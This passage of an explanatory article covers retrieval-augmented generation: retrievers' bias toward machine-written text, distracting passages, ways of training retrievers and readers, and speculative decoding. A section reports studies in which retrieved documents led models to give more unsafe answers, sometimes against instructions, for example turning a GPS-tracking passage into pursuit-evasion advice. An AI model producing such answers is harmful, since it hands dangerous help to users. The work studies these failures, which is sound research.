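| ANCE | −47.0 | −14.2 | −26.9 | −9.4 |
| BERM | −37.0 | −13.5 | −51.8 | −20.5 |
| TAS-B | −45.3 | −9.7 | −7.1 | −2.4 |
| Contriever | −25.5 | −5.5 | −22.6 | −6.5 |

BM25, an older formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the question, favoured the human texts. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because people also wrote the questions. The four neural retrievers, all trained on MS MARCO, favoured the rewrites. The bias is much smaller for the top five results, probably because the two versions often rank close together, so both are counted. A user who reads several results would notice less difference than one who reads only the first.

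Many search systems pass the best results to a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the question and each document together. Re-ranking can make the bias worse. After the re-ranker monoT5 reordered BM25's top 100 results on SciFact, the figure for the first result went from +23.9% to −67.3%.

### The perplexity explanation

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

PPL(d) = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log pᵢ )

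where *n* is the number of tokens and pᵢ the probability that the model gives to token *i* in its context. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity because language models tend to choose likely words.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity Trap* that retrievers favour machine-written text because its words are easier to predict. A retriever's encoder is trained first to predict missing words and then to score relevance. Their mathematical argument is that, under several simplifying assumptions, any change to a document's embedding that makes its words easier to predict also raises its relevance score.

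They tested the idea by having Llama 2 rewrite the same documents at different temperatures. At lower temperatures, the model chose likely words more often, so perplexity fell, and ANCE's relevance scores rose. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. But these correlations are based on averages over whole sets of rewrites, so they are weak evidence of which of two individual documents would rank higher.

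Wang and colleagues also used a two-stage regression to separate the effect of perplexity from that of meaning. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or a machine wrote it, and the second relates this prediction to the relevance score. The estimated effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection. However, the method assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If machine-written text had some other quality that retrievers favour, the regression would wrongly attribute its effect to perplexity.

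### The relevance-label explanation

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the preference at least partly to the relevance labels. People tend to mark clear, well-edited passages as relevant, while the negatives come from a more varied pool. A retriever can therefore lower its loss by learning what relevant passages usually look like, as well as how to tell whether a passage matches the question.

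With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, contrastive training leads to the score

s(q, d) = log [ p⁺(d | q) / p⁻(d | q) ] + C(q)

where p⁺ is how often a passage occurs as a relevant one for the question, p⁻ how often it occurs as a negative, and C(q) is the same for every passage. Suppose that, among passages with the same content, 80% of the relevant ones are polished but only 50% of the negatives are. Polish then adds log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47 to the score, and its absence adds log(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.92. That is a gap of 1.39 points between two passages that answer the question equally well. If machine-written text is usually polished, it gets this advantage too.

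Huang and colleagues found that the relevant passages in MS MARCO had lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection, and that machine rewrites differed from human texts in the same two ways. The differences in perplexity were modest, about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. Across 57.6 million question–document pairs, the strongest correlation between perplexity and score was −0.033, so perplexity accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

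The embeddings contain stronger evidence of a link. Rewriting a text by machine moved its embedding in a fairly consistent direction. In most collections, this direction was noticeably similar to the one from negatives to relevant passages in MS MARCO.

### Testing retrievers before and after training

If relevance labels cause the bias, retrievers trained without them should not share a preference for machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl tested this with four retrievers whose initial training used no human relevance labels. They also tested versions trained on MS MARCO, on the human texts of the test collection, and on Llama 2's rewrites of those texts. The table gives the Relative Δ for the first result.

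| Retriever and test collection | Before | MS MARCO | Human texts | Machine rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5, SciFact | −117.2 | −37.7 | −10.0 | −16.7 |
| E5, NQ320K | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| Contriever, SciFact | +19.9 | −25.5 | −16.5 | −57.1 |
| Contriever, NQ320K | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | −11.3 | −75.9 | +17.1 | −24.5 |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
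| AugTriever All, SciFact | +8.4 | −71.4 | −10.2 | −54.8 |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

Before training on MS MARCO, the retrievers had no common preference. Afterwards, seven of the eight results favoured machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl describe this as a consistent shift towards machine text, but only five of the eight results moved in that direction. In the other three, training weakened or reversed a strong existing preference for machine text.

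Some of the MS MARCO results are also unreliable because training made the retrievers much less accurate. After training, AugTriever TQGen+ ranked a correct human text first for only 3.0% of the 300 SciFact questions, down from 21.7%, and a correct rewrite first for 6.7%, down from 24.3%. Contriever is a better test because Xion and Nejdl used its published MS MARCO version, which remained accurate. Contriever's preference reversed in both collections.

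Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. They took the share of the top five places that went to human texts and subtracted the share that went to machine texts, giving higher places more weight. Five retrievers trained on relevance labels favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, although nine of these 70 results were not statistically significant. Their average score was about −0.10, so machine texts took 55% of the weighted places. Results for the other eight retrievers were mixed. Training three of those eight on MS MARCO raised the number of results that favoured machine text from 16 to 38 out of 42.

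Passage length explains part of the bias toward machine-written text. The rewrites in these datasets were mostly shorter than the originals, and retrievers often favour short passages. With longer rewrites from another model, the bias shrank but remained in 64 of the 70 combinations for the label-trained retrievers.

Xion and Nejdl tested the perplexity explanation by attaching BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever's encoder and checking whether the version of a text with lower perplexity also received the higher relevance score. It did about half the time, as it would by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for the original Contriever on SciFact. These perplexity estimates may be poor because BERT's layer was trained on the original encoder's output, and further training had changed the encoder. But Huang and colleagues measured perplexity with a separate language model and also found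 almost no relationship between perplexity and relevance scores.

### Changing only the negatives

The best evidence for the label explanation comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained BERT on MS MARCO several times and changed only the negatives. If the bias comes from a difference in style between relevant passages and negatives, it should shrink when both come from the same pool.

| Negatives | Average preference | Retrieval score (NDCG@5) |
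|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages for other questions in the batch | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| The same, plus a hard negative from the whole collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Only a hard negative from the whole collection | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| A hard negative chosen from other questions' relevant passages | −0.023 | 0.478 |

The last row matters most. Its negatives were also search results for the question, but people had marked them as relevant to something else, so they were similar in style to the relevant passages. The bias was as small as in the first row, which suggests that the pool the negatives come from matters more than whether they are hard. The averages somewhat exaggerate the improvement, because preferences for human text on some datasets cancel out preferences for machine text on others. If direction is ignored, the average preference in the first row was about half as strong as in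 the second.

The evidence supports relevance labels more than perplexity as the explanation, because changing the training passages changed the preference, while perplexity barely predicted individual scores. The two explanations overlap, since relevant passages differ from the rest partly in having lower perplexity. But labels can't be the only cause, because E5 strongly favoured machine text on SciFact before it was trained on any relevance labels. Huang and colleagues likewise call the labels a plausible contributor.

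It also isn't clear why some human-written training sets make retrievers favour human text instead. Training on NQ320K made all four of Xion and Nejdl's retrievers favour human text on that collection. But Huang and colleagues found that a published retriever trained only on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K, favoured machine text on all 14 datasets. One possible reason is that Xion and Nejdl trained and tested on the same collection, so their retrievers may have learned to recognise some of the original documents.

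The part of this bias that labels explain can reasonably be called data mismatch. In the training data, a polished style was weak evidence that a passage was relevant. In a collection full of machine rewrites, polish is little evidence of relevance, but the retriever still scores polished passages higher. In a 2024 survey, Dai, Xu and colleagues also treat source bias as a mismatch between distributions.

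### Preferences among human-written documents

The same mechanism should affect documents written and edited only by people. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) first tested this by adding a meaningless tag to 90% of the relevant documents in a small training set and to 10% of the others. The trained retrievers were then worse at finding relevant documents without the tag. This did not happen when half of each group had the tag.

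They then looked for natural equivalents of the tag in three leading retrievers. A simple classifier used only a document's embedding, without any question, to estimate how likely people were to have marked the document as relevant. It worked on new documents from several collections but was close to chance on others, including SciFact. Documents with high estimates tended to be broad, self-contained explanations, while those with low estimates were more often fragments, technical material or step-by-step instructions. A clothes shop's instructions for printing a returns label might therefore rank below a general page about its returns policy, even for a customer who wants the label.

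These preferences probably come from how people build the datasets. For one dataset, annotators wrote questions from the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, so introductory paragraphs were more likely to count as relevant.

Documents with high estimates might be easier to find for other reasons. To check, Valentini and colleagues matched Wikipedia paragraphs from the top and bottom tenths on features such as length, and had a language model write questions for them. The neural retrievers still found the high-estimate paragraphs much more easily, while the gap was considerably smaller for BM25. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove cause and effect in real retrievers. They found no drop in overall retrieval performance, so the usual benchmark scores may not show the problem.

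### The incentive to rewrite pages

Source bias gives publishers a reason to have a language model rewrite their pages. Rewriting costs little, and Dai and colleagues needed only a one-line prompt to produce rewrites that outranked the originals. Someone could also copy another site's article, rewrite it by machine and have the copy appear above the original. Dai and colleagues warn that attackers could use the bias to spread misinformation, much as spammers once used links to manipulate Google's rankings.

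So far, researchers have measured the bias only in laboratory collections. They have not tested a commercial search engine, which may use many other signals, or measured whether publishers who rewrite their pages get more visitors. The experiments also compare each rewrite with its own original. A real publisher would usually replace the original and compete with other people's pages, where differences in content could matter far more than style. In a RAG system, a higher rank also helps the text reach the language model that writes the answer, although *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reports that language models' own preference for machine text is weaker in that setting.

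A feedback loop is also possible. If machine-written pages rank higher, people will see them more often and may mark more of them as relevant, and the next retriever will learn from those marks. Xion and Nejdl tested one step of this loop by training retrievers on machine rewrites, and seven of their eight results favoured machine text. Contriever's figure on NQ320K was −49.7%, compared with +96.4% after training on the human originals. But every relevant passage in that training set was machine-written, whereas real training data would mix human and machine text. The rest of the loop is a projection, as is the prediction that human writing will become hard to find.

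### Reducing the bias and what it costs

One remedy is to penalise the bias during training. Dai and colleagues add a term to the loss for each question:

α · max(0, s(q, d_M) − s(q, d_H))

where d_M is the machine rewrite of a relevant document, d_H is the human original, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero unless the rewrite scores higher. As α increased, ANCE and BERM went from favouring machine text to favouring human text. Their accuracy on the human-written SciFact collection did not suffer, and BERM's improved. The developer has to generate rewrites of the training documents and retrain the retriever, however, and the test covered only one small collection.

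Wang and colleagues instead correct the scores of a finished retriever:

corrected score = s(q, d) − β · PPL(d)

where β is the effect of perplexity from their regression, which they estimate from 128 training examples. Because β is usually negative, the correction favours documents with higher perplexity. In 17 of 18 combinations of retriever and collection, the retrieval score fell by less than two points or rose. The exception was a BERT retriever on a collection about COVID-19, which fell from 53.7 to 45.9. The correction also overshot in ten cases and made the retriever favour human text. On one collection of scientific papers, BERT's bias went from −2.9% to +29.2%.

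The method's success is not good evidence that perplexity causes the bias. Machine text usually has lower perplexity, so a penalty on low perplexity will push it down the ranking regardless of why it ranked highly. The penalty will also push down predictable human writing.

Changing the negatives has a modest cost. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, using only relevant passages for other questions lowered the average retrieval score from 0.493 to 0.475. They also tried removing the direction that separates machine text from human text. If *v* is a document's embedding and *n* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new embedding is

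v − (v · n) · n

Removing this direction requires no retraining, and the operator has to do it only once per document. Across five retrievers, between 13% and 68% of the average bias remained afterward. The removal could also make the retriever less accurate, because the direction partly coincides with the one that separates relevant passages from negatives. Huang and colleagues report no retrieval scores after the change.

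## Retrieved documents that mislead the model reading them

Even without source bias, a retriever can return documents that make the reader's answer worse, because the retriever learns to find relevant passages rather than passages that lead the reader to the right answer. Ke, Kong and colleagues (2024) call this difference the preference gap in *Bridging the Preference Gap between Retrievers and LLMs*.

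### A relevant passage that leads to a wrong answer

Suppose the clothes shop's customer asks again whether she can return a jacket from the sale. The shop's documents include last year's sale page, which says customers can return sale jackets within 14 days, and this year's terms, which allow only exchanges on reduced items. The old page mentions both jackets and the sale, so it ranks first.

| Passage given to the reader | Relevance score | Chance of a right answer |
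|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40% |
| Last year's sale page | 0.82 | 5% |
| This year's terms | 0.74 | 90% |

The retriever did what its training rewarded, because the old page is about returning sale jackets, but the model reading it would have answered better with no document.

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GainRAG*, measure how much a passage *c* helps a reader produce the correct answer *a* to a question *q*. They adjust the reader's probabilities to

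p̃(a | q, c) ∝ p(a | q, c) · [p(a | q, c) / p(a | q)]^α

with α = 0.5, and rescale them so that they add up to 1. If the customer's question has only two possible answers, this turns the 90% into 97% and the 5% into 1.5%. A passage that changed nothing would stay at 40%. The adjustment gives a passage extra credit for moving the reader towards the right answer, so a passage gets less credit for an answer that the reader already knew.

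### How often relevant passages fail to help

Jiang and colleagues looked for the gap in two collections of questions that require facts from several documents. They retrieved 100 passages for each question and gave them to the reader model one at a time. Even when the passage contained the answer, the model was wrong nearly half the time. Most of its correct answers came when the passage did not contain the answer.

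These figures probably overstate the problem. Some questions need several passages, so the reader can fail even with a good one. Most of the 100 passages will also lack the answer, so every question the reader can answer from memory adds many right answers to that group.

Better evidence comes from cases where retrieval makes a system less accurate. On WebQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, Llama 3 8B scored 40.1 without retrieval and 34.2 with the top-ranked passage. The score averages two measures of how well an answer matches the correct one. Of the six datasets that Jiang and colleagues tested, retrieval lowered the score on two and raised it on four.

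Ke and colleagues found that the choice of passages matters more than their order. Shuffling five retrieved passages changed the results of Google's PaLM 2-S by only about 1%, while varying which single passage it received changed them by more than 5%. Search engines rank results carefully because people read from the top down, but a language model that receives all five passages at once may benefit little from the ranking.

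### Better retrievers find more convincing distractors

A better retriever finds more of the right passages, but the wrong passages it returns can also be more misleading. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) showed this by comparing BM25, a word-matching formula, with the neural retriever E5 on four language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recall within the top 40 results was 0.90 for E5 and 0.73 for BM25. As the models received more of E5's passages, their accuracy rose at first and then fell or levelled off. With BM25's passages, it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly.

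To check that the irrelevant passages were responsible, Jin and colleagues gave each reader model one correct passage and a varying number of irrelevant ones. Irrelevant passages retrieved by E5 hurt performance more than those retrieved by BM25, which hurt it more than random ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random irrelevant passages but not with retrieved ones.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading individual passages are. They gave a reader a question and one irrelevant passage, with an instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is

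DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | question, passage)

so a passage that always tempts the reader into answering scores 1. Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking had higher scores than those further down. Adding a re-ranker, which usually improves retrieval, raised the average score of the irrelevant passages in the top five. A passage that gets past two relevance models is apparently more likely to mislead a third model as well.

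Distracting passages can lower accuracy even when the reader model also has the correct passage. Across seven reader models, adding a passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points, while adding one with an effect below 0.2 lowered it by at most 5.4 points. A model's size gave it limited protection, as the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B still fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

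### Separating distraction from length

Extra passages also make the prompt longer, which can cause errors even if nothing in them is misleading. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) kept the length almost constant and varied how closely the extra passages matched the question. Each reader received one passage containing the answer, either alone or with 19 others that did not contain it. The "close" passages were BM25's top results, and the "distant" ones came from much further down its ranking. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

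| Reader | Correct passage alone | With 19 close passages | With 4 close and 15 distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

Replacing 15 of the close passages recovered 6 of the 28 points that Phi-2 had lost, which shows that distraction has an effect of its own. Length may explain much of the remaining loss, although the four close passages that were left may also have done harm. Qwen recovered 4.5 points, but this gain was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the passages were 80 words long instead of 50. With the shorter passages, Qwen did improve significantly on two less strict measures.

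Both of those reader models are small and old. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using 270 questions and whole documents. The unrelated documents were about as long as the related ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Reader | Source alone | 2 related | 2 unrelated | 4 related | 4 unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
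| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Related documents lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy more than unrelated ones did, and the difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the results for the two document counts. Gemini's accuracy hardly changed. Distraction therefore still affects some newer models, but it lowers their accuracy by a few points rather than by half. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of one or two points mean little.

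Systems that search repeatedly may be misled more, because one wrong passage can influence the next search. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, a 2026 study of scientific questions, found that accuracy was 84.8% in ordinary runs but 30.9% when the search had settled on the wrong family of chemicals. Distraction may not explain the whole difference, because difficult questions could cause both the bad searches and the wrong answers.

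### Whether the fault lies in the passages

Amiraz and colleagues found that different reader models ranked passages very similarly by how distracting they were, and concluded that distraction depends mostly on the passage and little on the reader. If so, "mismatch" is a misleading name for the problem, because a passage that misleads every reader isn't evidence of a poor fit between one retriever and one reader.

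Although the models tend to rank passages similarly by distracting effect, the strength of that effect can differ greatly between models. One question was which film features the song "On the Road Again" (*Honeysuckle Rose*). A passage written to mislead said that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for Falcon 3 3B but 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Falcon named the wrong film even when it was also given the correct passage. Some of the agreement in ranking may also come from the questions, because a model that answers from memory counts as distracted, and many models remember the same popular facts.

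Models seem to differ more in which passages help them than in which passages mislead them. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that the same 20 retrieved passages improved some models' accuracy much more than others'. This is compatible with the findings of Amiraz and colleagues. A passage can only help a model that can't already answer the question, and models differ in which questions they can answer, but a passage that plausibly suggests a wrong answer could mislead most of them.

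Many readers could also share weaknesses because their training data has the same gap. Jin and colleagues point out that standard training doesn't explicitly teach a language model to handle irrelevant search results. If that is the cause, training a reader on such results should help.

### Training the reader with distractors

Amiraz and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. In one version of the training data, the passages were the retriever's top five. In another, they were the most distracting passages the researchers could find or generate, and half of the questions also had one relevant passage. The table shows percentage accuracy on test questions from other collections.

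| Reader and test | No fine-tuning | Ordinary retrieved passages | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 67.8 | 67.6 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WebQuestions | 41.9 | 42.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 73.5 | 78.7 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WebQuestions | 40.6 | 48.0 | 51.0 |

Missing training examples therefore explain part of the problem. But most of the improvement came on questions with no relevant passage, where the reader had to ignore everything it received and answer from memory. On WebQuestions, the smaller model's accuracy on these questions rose from 20.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 35.0% with hard distractors. When a relevant passage was present, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 58.7%. Answering from memory would be of little use to the clothes shop, whose returns policy no model has learned, so the shop would prefer the assistant to say that it doesn't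 know.

The retriever used to build the training data also matters. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a reader trained on BM25's results did better with Contriever, while one trained on E5's results did better with another neural retriever, BGE. Training on a mixture of BM25 and E5 results worked best with all four retrievers. This suggests that retrievers make different kinds of mistakes and that a reader learns to handle the kinds in its training data.

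### Training the retriever on the reader's results

Another approach is to train the retriever to prefer passages that help the reader. The trainer runs the reader once with each candidate passage and records a score vᵢ for how well it did. If sᵢ is the retriever's own score, training then minimises

Σᵢ Pᵢ · log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ), where P = softmax(v) and Q = softmax(s)

Softmax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. In the shop's example, if vᵢ is the logarithm of the reader's chance of a right answer, the target shares are 5% for last year's page and 95% for this year's terms. The retriever's scores of 0.82 and 0.74 give shares of 52% and 48%, so training would lower the score of last year's page and raise the score of this year's terms.

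REPLUG, a 2023 method, trains only the retriever in this way. Atlas (2022) trains the retriever and the reader together, using the reader's results to guide the retriever. RA-DIT (2023) also trains both, so the reader learns to use retrieved passages while the retriever learns which ones the reader can use. Joint training can therefore correct faults in both models, but it requires access to the reader's weights. According to Ke and colleagues, most work on joint training has used readers with fewer than a billion parameters.

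Better ranking alone may not be enough. Ke and colleagues re-ranked five passages using a version of Atlas's feedback, but this made almost no difference when the reader model still received all five. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several documents, passing on only the top passage worked much better.

### A bridge between the two

Ke and colleagues leave the retriever and the reader unchanged and put a third model, called a bridge, between them. The bridge reads the question and the five retrieved passages, then outputs a list of passages for the reader. It can reorder the retrieved passages, repeat them or leave them all out.

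The bridge first learns from example lists, which the researchers build by repeatedly adding whichever passage most improves the final answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards the bridge for the quality of the reader's answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from PaLM 2-S on Natural Questions (real Google searches) and HotpotQA.

| Passages given to the reader | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
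|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 28.0 |
| Retriever's top five | 43.8 | 25.8 |
| Re-ranked with reader feedback, all five | 43.6 | 25.5 |
| Re-ranked with reader feedback, top one | 42.0 | 32.7 |
| Chosen by the bridge | 45.4 | 35.6 |

The bridge helped most on HotpotQA, where ordinary retrieval had made the answers worse. In a book review completion task, it gave the model no passages in about 25,000 of 41,331 cases.

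Jiang and colleagues use a smaller model to select one passage from the top 100, or a background passage that the reader wrote itself in case none of the retrieved ones is useful. This raised the average score on all six collections compared with ordinary retrieval. On WebQuestions, the score rose from 34.2 to 40.8, only slightly above the 40.1 that the reader scored without retrieval. When the background passage was removed, the reader's answers still improved even though, in some cases, the selected passages contained the answer less often, which is direct evidence that the most relevant passage and the most useful one can differ.

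A bridge suits a company like the shop, which rents its reader and can't retrain it, but the bridge fits one reader and may have to change when the reader does. Ke and colleagues trained a bridge with PaLM 2-S and then used it with the smaller PaLM 2-XXS. The smaller model's accuracy on Natural Questions was 30.6%, compared with 31.9% with no bridge and 39.9% with a bridge trained with that model. Bridges also transferred poorly between datasets. One trained on emails lowered PaLM 2-S's accuracy on Natural Questions to 35.6%.

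### More unsafe answers with retrieval

Retrieval can also change which questions a model refuses to answer. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) found that retrieval made most of the eleven models they tested less safe. A company might expect the opposite, because the answers should come from documents it has chosen.

Each model received 5,592 questions that it should have refused, first alone and then with five paragraphs that BM25 had retrieved from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. Llama Guard 2, a guard model, classified the answers. Two models also checked the paragraphs, and 94.7% of the sets of five contained nothing that both flagged as unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

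| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
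| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Unsafe documents were the most harmful, but they were too rare to explain most of the increase in unsafe answers. Llama 3 8B's overall rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and about 82% of its unsafe answers came when the retrieved documents were safe. Gemma 7B had a low rate, which An and colleagues attribute to poor reading because the model also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents.

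A sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when supplied with safe documents showed two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases, it added knowledge from its own training, against its instructions. Even a single document could change a model's behaviour, and more documents made unsafe answers more likely.

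An and colleagues suspect that safety training is partly responsible. A model learns to refuse harmful questions that arrive on their own, but a RAG prompt asks it to summarise sources. If so, the reader model's safety training has a coverage gap. A model may also treat a topic as acceptable because relevant documents accompany it. An and colleagues did not retrain a model to test either explanation.

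Some of the increase could be measurement error. Llama Guard 2 evidently recognised ordinary refusals, since several models had rates near zero without documents. But it may have been less reliable on answers that quote or discuss documents, because guard models can make more mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of response.

### Controlling what the documents contain

When documents come from real retrieval, it is hard to tell whether they supplied the harmful information or only changed the model's behaviour. To separate these possibilities, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five models 346 harmful questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not contain it, and with unrelated articles.

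The table shows how often the responses contained the specific information in a reference answer. This rate measures accuracy, and some accurate responses were not harmful.

| Model | No documents | Answer in document | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
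| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three guard models also checked each response for harm, and a response counted as harmful if at least two flagged it. All five models gave harmful responses most often when a document contained the answer. When the documents covered the same topic but lacked the answer, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4 gave them slightly more often than without documents, but still very rarely. Only Qwen remained clearly more harmful. In one case, it wrote that the documents lacked the necessary information and then described how to disperse a chemical agent anyway.

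Some of the large increases in the second column came from the documents supplying facts that the models didn't know, rather than from weaker safeguards. The same five models answered 4% to 10% of harmless questions correctly without documents and 82% to 92% with the right document. Even when the document contained the harmful answer, Llama and Phi-4 gave it in only about 41% of cases, so their safety training still had a considerable effect.

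This test supports An and colleagues' general warning that a model's safety without documents poorly predicts its safety with them. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents but the least safe when the documents contained the answer or covered the same topic. The claim that safe documents can make a safe model unsafe has weaker support, since the effect was clear in only one model. Two differences between the studies may explain this. An and colleagues' "safe" documents could still contain useful details, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed documents that answered the question even in part. Their benchmark also leaves out legal and financial advice, which An and colleagues included.

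Longer prompts alone don't seem to be the cause, because unrelated documents produced the fewest harmful responses in every model. This is also some evidence against the idea that any document takes a model outside its safety training. But with unrelated documents, many responses were refusals for lack of information, not for safety reasons. A model with weakened safeguards could therefore look safe because it had been told to use only documents about birds or gardens.

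*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that safety scores fell when agents gained access to retrieval, and that adding safety instructions to the prompt did not reliably prevent the drop. An and colleagues recommend safety training designed for RAG. To test whether the cause is a lack of training examples with retrieved documents, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same harmful questions, include documents for only one copy, and then compare the two on new questions with documents.

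## A mismatch that costs only speed: draft models in text generation

A language model normally writes one token at a time, and each token takes a full run of the model. Speculative decoding saves time by having a small draft model guess the next few tokens, which the large target model then checks in a single run. The two models have often learned from different data and disagree about what comes next. Under the standard acceptance rule, this disagreement makes the system slower but doesn't change the probability of any output.

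Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) introduced the method at Google in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. They noted that large models often spend more time moving data out of memory than doing arithmetic. This leaves the processor with spare capacity, so checking five positions can take about as long as computing one. A translation model with 11 billion parameters ran 2.6 times as fast when they paired it with a draft model of 77 million.

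### The acceptance rule

Write p(x) for the probability that the target model gives to token *x*, and q(x) for the draft model's. The draft model picks a token at random according to *q*, and the system keeps it with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

If the system rejects the token, it also discards the guesses that follow. It then draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to

max(0, p(x) − q(x))

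so the replacement is always a token that the draft model proposes too rarely.

Suppose the clothes shop's assistant has written "We can offer you a" and the next token is "refund", "swap" or "voucher".

| Next token | Target | Draft | Chance of keeping it | Drafted and kept | Added as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| swap | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
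| voucher | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The system keeps the drafted token 70% of the time. The only token it ever rejects is "voucher", which the draft model proposes four times as often as the target model would. The only token the draft model proposes too rarely is "refund", so "refund" is always the replacement, which raises its total probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The last column matches the target's probabilities exactly.

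The same argument works for any probabilities. The chance that the system drafts and keeps token *x* is min(p(x), q(x)), and adding these up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate, *a*. Rejections therefore have probability 1 − a. The shortfalls also add up to 1 − a, so the replacement step gives each token exactly what it lacks:

min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x)

Even random guesses from the draft model would leave the output distribution unchanged. The check can be exact because the target model's probabilities define the correct output, whereas a judge or a reader has no such standard for what it receives.

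### What disagreement costs

Each round of drafting and checking produces at least one token, because the target model supplies either a replacement or, if the system keeps every guess, one extra token. The second guess counts only if the system also kept the first, and so on. If acceptances are independent and the draft model proposes *g* tokens, the expected number of tokens per round is

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

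With four drafted tokens, each pass of the large model yields an average of 2.77 tokens at an acceptance rate of 0.7 and 1.94 at 0.5. These figures assume that each drafted token has the same, independent chance of being accepted, which is only approximately true because some stretches of text are easier to guess than others.

Drafting also takes time. If the draft model proposes *g* tokens per round, and each takes a fraction *c* as long as a run of the target model, the speedup is the average number of tokens generated per round divided by 1 + *g* · *c*. With *g* = 4 and *c* = 0.1, an acceptance rate of 0.7 makes generation about twice as fast, but a rate below about 0.29 makes it slower than using the target model alone.

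Drafting can slow a real system down even when the acceptance rate is fairly high. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, tried a simple drafting method that uses no neural network. It averaged 2.47 tokens per round, but the overhead of checking made generation take 40% longer than without drafting.

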